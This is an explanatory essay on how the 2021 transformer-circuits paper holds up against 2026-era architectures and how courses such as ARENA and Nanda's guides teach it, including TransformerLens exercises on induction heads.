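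The 2023 study had only ruled out the alternatives to Adam, so it didn't claim to have proved that Adam was responsible. Caples and Neuhaus tested the idea directly in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They reproduced the large coordinates in a 12-million-parameter model and found no privileged basis when they replaced Adam with stochastic gradient descent. Together the two studies make a good case that Adam is responsible, although the direct test covers only one very small model.

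The rotation argument is therefore correct about what the architecture permits, but it doesn't determine which of many equivalent models training will produce. The architecture also leaves the relative sizes of queries and keys open. Doubling W_Q and halving W_K leaves W_QK unchanged, but according to *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), no standard optimiser treats all such equivalent weights alike. For example, if W_Q and W_K are single numbers, (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both have product 1. Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to the other, so a step of 0.1 turns the first pair into (1.1, 1.1), with a product of 1.21, and the second into (2.05, 0.7), with a product of about 1.44.

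Newer optimisers may weaken the preference for particular axes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models trained mostly with Muon, which adjusts each matrix's update as a whole instead of weight by weight, as Adam does. Rotating a matrix's gradient rotates Muon's update in the same way. But DeepSeek still used a variant of Adam for the embedding and the output matrix, so large coordinates could persist.

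### Changes to the attention formula

In a rotary model, a matrix Θ_i rotates the query at position i and Θ_j rotates the key at position j. The attention score is

(Θ_i W_Q x_i)ᵀ (Θ_j W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ Θ_{j−i} W_K x_j

because undoing one rotation and applying the other leaves a rotation by the difference. As with DeepSeek-V3, no single W_QK works for every distance, and the table of scores between tokens also changes with distance.

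Some models limit this. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) explains that the full-attention layers of Google's Gemma 4 rotate only a quarter of the coordinate pairs. The other three quarters contribute an ordinary W_QK term that is the same at every distance. They could do what the slowest pairs do in Wendler's induction head. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose global layers use no position information.

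**Shared keys and values.** In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. If head h belongs to group g, then

W_QK^h = (W_Q^h)ᵀ W_K^g and W_OV^h = W_O^h W_V^g

According to *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026), the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has 32 query heads per layer. They share 16 sets of keys and values in layers that attend only to the last 1,024 tokens, and 4 sets in the 10 layers that attend to the whole context. In those 10 layers, each group of eight heads reads the same 512 numbers from each token, though each head can write something different. In the models in *A Mathematical Framework*, a second head with the same attention pattern could move additional information, but here it can't if both heads are in the same group.

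According to *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the larger versions of Gemma 4 also reuse keys as values in the global layers. Apart from normalisation and rotation, W_V then equals W_K, so the QK and OV circuits share a factor. A head in these layers can't move information that its keys leave out, so where it looks and what it moves are less independent than in 2021.

**Normalised queries and keys.** Many models apply RMSNorm to each query and key before comparing them. Leaving out the gains, and writing ρ for the root mean square of a vector, the score becomes

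x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / (ρ(q_i) ρ(k_j))

The numerator is the old score. Dividing by ρ(q_i) scales all scores at position i equally, but dividing by ρ(k_j) can change their order. Suppose the query is (1, 0) and two keys are (1, 0) and (3, 4). The old scores are 1 and 3, but the normalised scores are 2 and 1.2, so the first key now has the higher score. Expanding the score into pairs of earlier outputs still works for the numerator, but every part of a key also affects its denominator.

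**Gates.** *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model that multiplies a head's mixture of values by a learned gate before W_O, in the layers with a short attention window. If g_i is the gate at position i, the fixed W_OV becomes

W_O diag(g_i) W_V

The information a head moves can now depend on the current token, which removes the cause of the "keep in bay" bug. If one entry of the value of "keep" raises " mind" and another raises " bay", the gate can pass only the first after " in" and only the second after " at", so one head can store both phrases without the errors.

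DeepSeek-V4 departs furthest from the 2021 formula. It merges the entries of neighbouring tokens into compressed ones, so a column of the attention pattern often stands for a block of tokens. Each entry serves as both key and value for all heads, so the values are rotated too, and the model rotates each head's output back by the current position. If c_j is the entry before rotation, the head sums A_ij W_O Θ_{j−i} c_j over j, so the OV half also depends on distance. Each head also has a learned number that the softmax adds to its denominator, so its attention weights can sum to almost zero and it no longer needs to place unused attention on the start token.

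### Experts and parallel streams

Many large models replace each MLP layer with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller MLPs of which only a few run for any token. The layer's output is

Σ_{e∈E(x)} a_e(x) f_e(x)

where a router chooses the set E(x) and the weights a_e(x). In the model Kimi K3, according to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), the router picks 16 of 896 experts, and two more run for every token. The virtual weights from an attention head to an expert matter only when the router selects that expert. The router starts from a linear map, so path expansion can still show which tokens and heads favour which expert. In its first few blocks, DeepSeek-V4 chooses experts by a fixed rule from the token's identity alone.

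The residual stream itself has also changed. DeepSeek-V4 keeps several streams in parallel. If the rows of X_l are the streams before layer l, the update is

X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + c_l F_l(a_l X_l)

The row a_l mixes the streams into one input for the layer F_l, the column c_l distributes the output, and the matrix B_l mixes the streams with one another. Applying the formula twice gives the input to layer 3:

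a_3 X_3 = a_3 B_2 B_1 X_1 + (a_3 B_2 c_1) F_1 + (a_3 c_2) F_2

where F_1 and F_2 stand for the layers' outputs. Both brackets are single numbers, which in the paper's models would equal 1. Suppose there are two streams, c_1 has entries 1.8 and 0.2, B_2 has rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), and a_3 is (0.1, 0.9). Then B_2 c_1 has entries 1.4 and 0.6, and the first bracket is 0.14 + 0.54 = 0.68. The virtual weights from layer 1 to layer 3 are the same matrix as before, multiplied by 0.68. However, the model computes a, B and c from the text, so this number changes from token to token.

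As *xHC* (2026) points out, multiplying many unconstrained mixing matrices can amplify or shrink a signal. *mHC* (2025), also from DeepSeek, prevents this by requiring the entries of B_l to be non-negative and its rows and columns to sum to 1. This also preserves part of the old picture, because mixing doesn't change the total of all the streams when the columns sum to 1, and each layer adds a multiple of its output to that total. But layers read a weighted mixture of the streams, not their total. *Motif 3* (2026) uses a modified version of mHC with four streams.

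Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, note that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. They trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters, removed two streams at a time and then restored one. When they removed streams 0 and 2, restoring either one undid 75–81% of the change in the predictions. When they removed streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the change but restoring stream 1 undid only 67%, even though the two streams held fairly similar information. The model was too weak for ordinary tests of factual recall, so these results are weak evidence about how large models use their streams.

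Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals instead. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), its 93 layers are divided into 8 blocks, so each layer mixes at most nine vectors: the token embedding, a summary of each finished block, and the running sum within the current block. The learned mixing weights again multiply the virtual weights.

| Change | Open models from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rotary positions | Gemma 4, DeepSeek-V4, ZGCM-1, Arcee Trinity Large (local layers only) |
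| Shared keys and values | Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4, ZGCM-1, Arcee Trinity Large |
| Normalised queries and keys | Gemma 4, DeepSeek-V4, ZGCM-1, Arcee Trinity Large |
| Gated attention | ZGCM-1 (local layers only), Arcee Trinity Large |
| Mixture of experts | DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3, one version of Gemma 4 |
| Several streams or weighted depth mixing | DeepSeek-V4, Motif 3, Kimi K3 |

### What still holds

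Each head in a layer still adds its own contribution, because W_O splits into one block per head. Gemma 4 also normalises after each layer, which divides all the contributions by a common factor but doesn't mix them. The limits on rank still apply, because each head compresses what it reads into a short vector.

Path expansion still works between MLP or expert layers on a single text if a researcher freezes the divisors, gates and mixing weights as well as the attention patterns. But the researcher can conclude far less from the weights alone, because more of these factors depend on the text.

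In a rotary model, the eigenvalue test for matching tokens applies to one distance between tokens at a time. Normalising queries and keys also complicates the test. It divides by positive numbers, so it doesn't reverse the sign of any score, but it can change which token scores highest.

The induction algorithm needs only shifted keys, matching and copying, none of which depends on the details that have changed. Llama 2 and Llama 3, for example, have token induction heads although they use RMSNorm and rotary positions. But newer designs restrict where such heads can be. In the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, a head that copies from more than 1,024 tokens back must be in one of the 10 global layers, out of 60 layers in total.

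## 2022 to 2026: why courses adopted the paper, and how they teach it now

Most of the corrections described above came after "A Mathematical Framework" had become a standard first text. Its adoption is easiest to trace through Neel Nanda's advice to newcomers, which he has revised several times since 2022.

### Nanda's reading lists and guides

In autumn 2022, Nanda sorted the literature into four priority groups in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*. He put "A Mathematical Framework" in the first group, with *Zoom In* and *Toy Models of Superposition*. He told readers to study the residual stream, the paths from tokens to logits and the two circuits of an attention head, and to understand why skip-trigram bugs happen and why an induction head needs K-composition. He said they could skim or skip eigenvalues and tensor products, which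 he thought had "the worst effort per unit insight of the paper".

Nanda rewrote the list in 2024 as *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*. Much of the new version covers sparse autoencoders and other work that didn't exist two years earlier, but his advice on this paper hardly changed. The paper is now the only entry under "Foundational Work", and he calls it an "absolute classic". He added that readers should first be able to program a basic transformer such as GPT-2.

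His advice is sound on tensor products but more debatable on eigenvalues. The eigenvalue test summarises a table of 2.5 billion entries in one number, and Kamath and colleagues still found a version of it useful on Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. A beginner can postpone it, but someone who wants to analyse weights will need it eventually.

The paper had a smaller role in Nanda's guides for beginners than in his reading lists. In an early getting-started guide, the main task was to write GPT-2 from scratch in a notebook that tests each part. Understanding the half of the paper before the two-layer models was a bonus, so a student who stopped there would not have reached induction heads. A separate guide to the prerequisites, by Nanda and Smith, points readers to a tutorial by Nelson Elhage and a syllabus by Jacob Hilton, and then to Nanda's reading list.

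### TransformerLens

Nanda also developed a software library for the field, EasyTransformer, which he later renamed TransformerLens. In his 2022 list, while still developing the library, he recommended its code as a clear implementation of a transformer. Students can open its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* in a browser and run it on Google's computers. The notebook turns off gradients to save memory, since students run models without training them.

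arena-in-12-weeks' *Introduction to mechanistic interpretability*, an unofficial study guide, explains the library's two main tools. An activation cache stores the intermediate values from a run under fixed names. A hook is a function that the program calls when it reaches one of these values, and it can read or change the value. With these tools, the paper's thought experiment of running a model twice takes only a few lines of code. Students cache the attention patterns in the first run and use hooks to insert them in the second.

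The library keeps the paper's names for the weight matrices but reverses the order of multiplication, because it stores token vectors as rows:

| In the paper | In TransformerLens |
|---|---|
| W_E, W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O, W_U | The same names |
| Attention patterns of the first layer | `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` |
| Residual stream entering the second layer | `blocks.1.hook_resid_pre` |
| W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K | `W_Q @ W_K.T` |
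| W_OV = W_O W_V | `W_V @ W_O` |
| OV circuit, W_U W_O W_V W_E | `W_E @ W_V @ W_O @ W_U` |

Students who copy the paper's order and type `W_O @ W_V` get no error, but the result is a 64-by-64 matrix instead of a 768-by-768 one. Its non-zero eigenvalues are correct, so the eigenvalue test for W_OV would still work. Its norm would generally be wrong, which is the same problem that caused the error in the paper's composition diagram.

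TransformerLens also has a class called FactoredMatrix for low-rank products. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and four bytes per number, a full OV circuit takes 10 gigabytes as a single matrix. The class stores it as two factors, W_E W_V and W_O W_U, which have 3.2 million entries each and take about 26 megabytes together. A student can therefore study the circuit on an ordinary laptop.

### How ARENA turned the paper into an exercise

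The best-known course built on this software is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* describes a five-chapter programme, created and run by Callum McDougall, with all exercises and solutions public. ARENA's second run, in 2023, lasted six weeks and ended with a project each participant chose.

Students first build a transformer, then reverse-engineer an induction circuit in unit 1.2. The model in that unit closely follows the paper's design. It has two layers with 12 attention heads each, has no MLP layers or layer normalisation, and adds position vectors only when computing queries and keys.

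1. **Look at the attention patterns.** Students run the model on ordinary text and write functions that detect simple patterns. For a previous-token head, the function averages the entries just below the diagonal of A. One head in the first layer has a very high score.
2. **Find the induction heads.** Students feed the model 50 random tokens, followed by the same 50 again. An induction head in the second half should attend 49 positions back, to the token after the earlier copy. Two heads in the second layer do so.
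3. **Measure their effect.** Students split the logit of the correct token into 25 parts, one for the direct path and one for each head. They then use hooks to set one head's output to zero at a time and see how much the loss rises.
4. **Check that the heads copy.** For each token in the vocabulary, students check whether the OV circuit raises the token's own logit more than any other. With one of the induction heads, this is true of only about 31% of tokens. When they add the OV matrices of both heads, it rises to about 96%.
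5. **Check the previous-token head.** Students multiply its W_QK by the position vectors on both sides, which gives its attention pattern directly from the weights. Nearly all the attention goes to the previous position.
6. **Find the K-composition.** Students split the stream that enters the second layer into 14 parts: the token vector, the position vector and the outputs of the 12 first-layer heads. A second-layer attention score then has 14 × 14 = 196 terms. (The paper has 169 because it leaves out position.) For the induction heads, the term that matters most pairs the token vector in the query with the previous-token head's output in the key.
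7. **Check the matching.** Students multiply out the weights along this path and test whether each token's query matches that token's own copied identity best.

The fourth step addresses Wendler's question of whether a single head can copy every token or several divide the vocabulary. In this model, two heads divide it. Each head's OV matrix has rank at most 64, but the sum of the two matrices can have rank 128. Adding them makes sense because both heads attend to the same tokens. Students can't add the heads' QK circuits in the same way, because each head applies its own softmax to its scores.

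ARENA reverses the paper's order, so students see the behaviour first and then use the algebra to explain it. *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, an unofficial guide to the unit, calls this an evidence ladder, in which attention patterns give clues, logit attribution measures contributions, and the weights show the mechanism. This is a good way to teach the subject because students know what they are trying to explain before they start the algebra.

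Not every learner gets as far as the weights. SasankYadati's *mech-interp-basics*, a public record of one learner's progress, starts with attention patterns, moves on to detectors, induction heads and logit attribution, and ends with ablation. These topics cover the first three steps above but not the last four, which come closest to the paper's own method.

### Use at universities

David Bau's group at Northeastern University has used the paper in a course where students write chapters on the readings. One chapter covered the paper's account of transformers. In the next, dated 10 October 2024, Demidov and Goswami review the QK and OV circuits and the three kinds of composition, then discuss the 2022 follow-up paper and Singh and colleagues' study of how induction heads form. They provide a notebook where readers can look for induction heads in their own text, and recommend McDougall's illustrated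 walkthrough for the mathematics.

Six weeks later, Poncini (2024) gave a talk at Aalto University in Finland, *Transformer mechanistic interpretability*, based on the paper, the ARENA tutorial and Taylor's introduction to graphical tensor notation. Nanda tells beginners to skip tensor products, but not every teacher has followed this advice.

These examples show that the paper reached universities, but not how widely. There is little evidence that university courses assigned it in 2025 and 2026. The syllabus for a course called *AI Interpretability* assigns Anthropic's 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders and its 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* in the later weeks. In 2025 Goodfire published guest lectures on steering models and testing causal explanations of them, including one on "algorithmic primitives", the basic operations that transformers use. Universities now teach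 interpretability, but the subject has grown well beyond this one paper.

### Why this paper?

No controlled study appears to have compared students who began with the paper with students who began with something else. Explanations of its success therefore have to rely on teachers' choices and learners' reports, neither of which shows that the paper teaches better than an alternative would.

One explanation is that later research assumes its vocabulary. The 2024 survey *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* reintroduces the paper's paths, OV circuits and virtual heads. *Paper Review* (2025), a set of notes on the survey, gives its simplified formula for a two-layer model:

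f(x) = x W_U + x W_OV¹ W_U + x W_OV² W_U + x W_OV¹ W_OV² W_U

This formula has the same four kinds of path as the paper's expansion: one direct path, one through each head and one through both. But it leaves out the attention patterns, so it describes only what happens when every head attends to the current token. A student who learned path expansion from it would see how paths multiply but wouldn't learn how information moves between tokens.

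*Explaining the Transformer Circuits Framework by Example* also defines a circuit as the paper does, as an interpretable and linear part of a transformer's operations. It teaches the QK and OV circuits with a one-layer model that has to output the highest number in its input. The QK circuit can give larger numbers more attention while the OV circuit copies them. There are so few possible tokens that a reader can see each circuit's whole table at once, which is impossible with a vocabulary of 50,000.

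Students need the paper's vocabulary, but they can learn it elsewhere. That need is therefore a better explanation of why courses teach the paper's ideas than of why they assign the paper itself.

The models' small size must have helped too. A two-layer attention-only model of the paper's dimensions has about 82 million weights, nearly all of them in the embedding and unembedding. At four bytes each, they take about 330 megabytes. GPT-2 small isn't much larger, though, so size alone can't explain why beginners study attention-only models first. These models also offer a mechanism that a student can check from beginning to end.

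Induction heads suit this purpose unusually well. arena-in-12-weeks' *Opening the box* introduces them by showing a model that learns to predict fifty random tokens. Because the sequence repeats, students know the right answer at every position in the second half. They can then look for the same behaviour in a real language model. *Find the induction heads in GPT-2* does this as an exercise for Hilton's curriculum. The exercise took about eight hours, mostly on ARENA's material.

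Anthropic's own exercises seem to have mattered less than ARENA's. On the blog Fruit of Preterition, the author asks readers to design an induction head and credits ARENA, but had only glanced at Anthropic's problems. The blog's version is also easier, because readers may write any information about a token that is available at its position into the residual stream, and don't have to choose dimensions or fill in matrices.

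The exercises and tools also came too late to explain why courses first adopted the paper, though they probably helped it keep its place. Nanda gave the paper top priority in 2022, when EasyTransformer was still unfinished and ARENA's second run was months away.

### A small field with few alternatives

Beginners may also have read this paper because there was little else available and the people who taught them already knew it. The evidence for this is fairly strong. In April 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, which describes itself as the first comprehensive review of the field, still found the most accessible introductions "scattered in a blog or list format". Of the seven it cites, three are by Nanda and three have Olah as first author. Both were leading contributors to "A Mathematical Framework".

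Nanda has said the field was "tiny" when he entered it. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he attributed much of his success to luck and good timing, since people who join a fast-growing field early can soon be among its most experienced members. In February 2023, according to AXRP, he was working independently and producing resources to help the field grow, shortly before he joined DeepMind. A newcomer could read the paper on Nanda's recommendation, watch his video about it and then test its claims with his software.

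The courses came from the same circle. According to *ARENA*, a web page by a member of a study group, the ARENA programme grew out of MLAB, a training course by Redwood Research, where Shlegeris works. The London Initiative for Safe AI normally hosts ARENA. The programme teaches with Nanda's library, and Nanda recommends ARENA, so their recommendations of the paper are not independent evidence that it is a good place to start.

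The small size of the community probably explains how the paper became popular better than any advantage it has as a teaching text. Two viewers of Nanda's walkthrough had struggled with the paper, and he had called it confusing in places. But a small community doesn't explain why teachers built so many exercises around induction heads, since the same people had written about many other results. In 2022 Nanda also promoted his own work on grokking and suggested that beginners might replicate it. By 2025 he was advising them not to work on such artificial tasks, but he still recommended "A Mathematical Framework" for learning how transformers work. The comparison is imperfect, because the first piece of advice was about choosing research projects and the second was about learning the basics, but it suggests that the paper kept its place partly because its description of transformers remained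 useful.

### One month of reading, then research

Nanda recommends a different approach in a guide for aspiring researchers, last updated in September 2025. He tells them to spend at most a month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics and then learn by doing research, starting with projects of one to five days. He considers reading papers for months before writing any code a common mistake, especially among academics.

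Nanda now lists "A Mathematical Framework" under linear algebra instead of among the papers to read. He highly recommends giving the paper to a chatbot and asking for exercises that test the student's intuitions about transformers. He still links to his 2024 reading list, but tells readers to skim most papers and study at least one, not necessarily this one, carefully and in full.

The techniques Nanda considers essential are probes, sparse autoencoders, collecting the texts that activate a component most strongly, and activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another. The paper's own methods aren't among them. He rates direct logit attribution, which follows from the paper's view of the residual stream, as only "nice-to-have". He calls ARENA's unit 1.2 essential but tells students to prioritise its first three sections, on tools,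 direct observation and patching, over the fourth, in which they reverse-engineer the induction circuit from its weights.

Beginners don't always follow this plan. In *Neel Nanda's tutorial*, a learner working through the guide turned the suggestion about chatbot exercises into an instruction to read the paper, and noted that it was "Kind of too complicated for me right now", though they already felt comfortable with linear algebra. In *On Learning Mechanistic Interpretability*, another learner describes pairing each part of the paper with an ARENA exercise on the same ideas, to check whether they had understood it. This seems better than reading the paper alone, since a student who misunderstands K-composition will soon get the wrong numbers in the exercise.

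Nanda's advice reflects a change in his view of the field. He used to be excited about reverse-engineering whole models, but by 2025 he thought this ambition was "basically doomed". He thinks models have some high-level structure that people can understand and a very long tail of minor heuristics that they can't. Researchers can ignore these heuristics for many practical purposes, but not if they want guarantees or claim to understand most of a model. He now prefers research that uses a model's internals for a practical purpose, such as finding out whether the model is lying. In December 2025 he linked to new posts on this approach.

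This weakens one reason for assigning the paper, since it presented small models as a first step towards reverse-engineering large ones. The other reason is unaffected, because someone who wants to change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to the residual stream has to know what the stream is and which components read from it.

### What courses put beside it

ARENA has added eight sets of exercises. Two are on probes and "activation oracles", one is on attribution graphs, and the other five are in a new chapter on alignment science. ARENA recommends only the unit on building a transformer as a prerequisite for all eight, though Unit 1.2, which covers induction heads, is useful preparation for some. A student can now do much of the course without reverse-engineering an induction head.

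Introductory courses on AI safety focus more on whether interpretability will be useful at all. BlueDot's *Unit 6* includes a list of ways the research might reduce risk and an essay that argues against nearly all of them. Nanda's getting-started guide, the ARENA chapter on transformers and *Toy Models of Superposition* are optional.

MAIA, a student group at MIT, asks participants to give the strongest arguments for and against relying on interpretability to detect deceptive AI. Its recommended readings include one study in which researchers searched for a model's hidden objective and another on probes that detect deliberately planted bad behaviour. It lists *Toy Models of Superposition* as further reading.

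How much of the paper a course teaches depends on its purpose. People who will write code to detect deception probably need to know why W_OV has rank 64, while people who are only discussing the topic don't. That may be why the 2021 paper's ideas are most prominent in courses with a lot of programming.

### Do the materials mention the corrections?

Some teaching materials mention criticisms of the paper, but a student can easily miss them. The best example is Nanda's 2024 list, where he warns that the paper somewhat overstates how fully we can understand tiny attention-only models, credits Shlegeris for the point and links to the criticism. His 2022 list predates this criticism, but in it he had already called the claim that induction heads form at nearly the same time in all models "somewhat overblown". His preliminary experiments suggested that the timing depends on the learning rate and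 on how a model represents position.

ARENA's exercise corrects the likely misunderstanding that a head is always the right unit to study, because students find that one head copies 31% of tokens and two together copy 96%. FactoredMatrix calculates norms from singular values, which avoids the mistake in the paper's composition diagram. By default, TransformerLens also folds most of layer normalisation into the weights when it loads a model, leaving only a division. But handling these problems automatically may keep students from noticing them. The ARENA model has no normalisation, so students don't have to deal with the remaining division until they study a model such as GPT-2.

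Demidov and Goswami's chapter includes none of the known corrections. It confuses the roles of the two heads, and it reports that most heads that contribute positively to in-context learning are induction heads but omits that Olsson and colleagues ran the ablations behind this result only on small models. One student does mention the table that grades the evidence by model size, and doubts that a single loss-based score is very informative about specific tasks. Yin and Steinhardt's results later supported that doubt.

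Nanda's suggestion to generate exercises with a chatbot carries a similar risk. The main text of the paper still contains the original claims, so a chatbot that relies on it may write questions with wrong expected answers. Students can reduce this risk by also giving the chatbot Shlegeris's counterexample.
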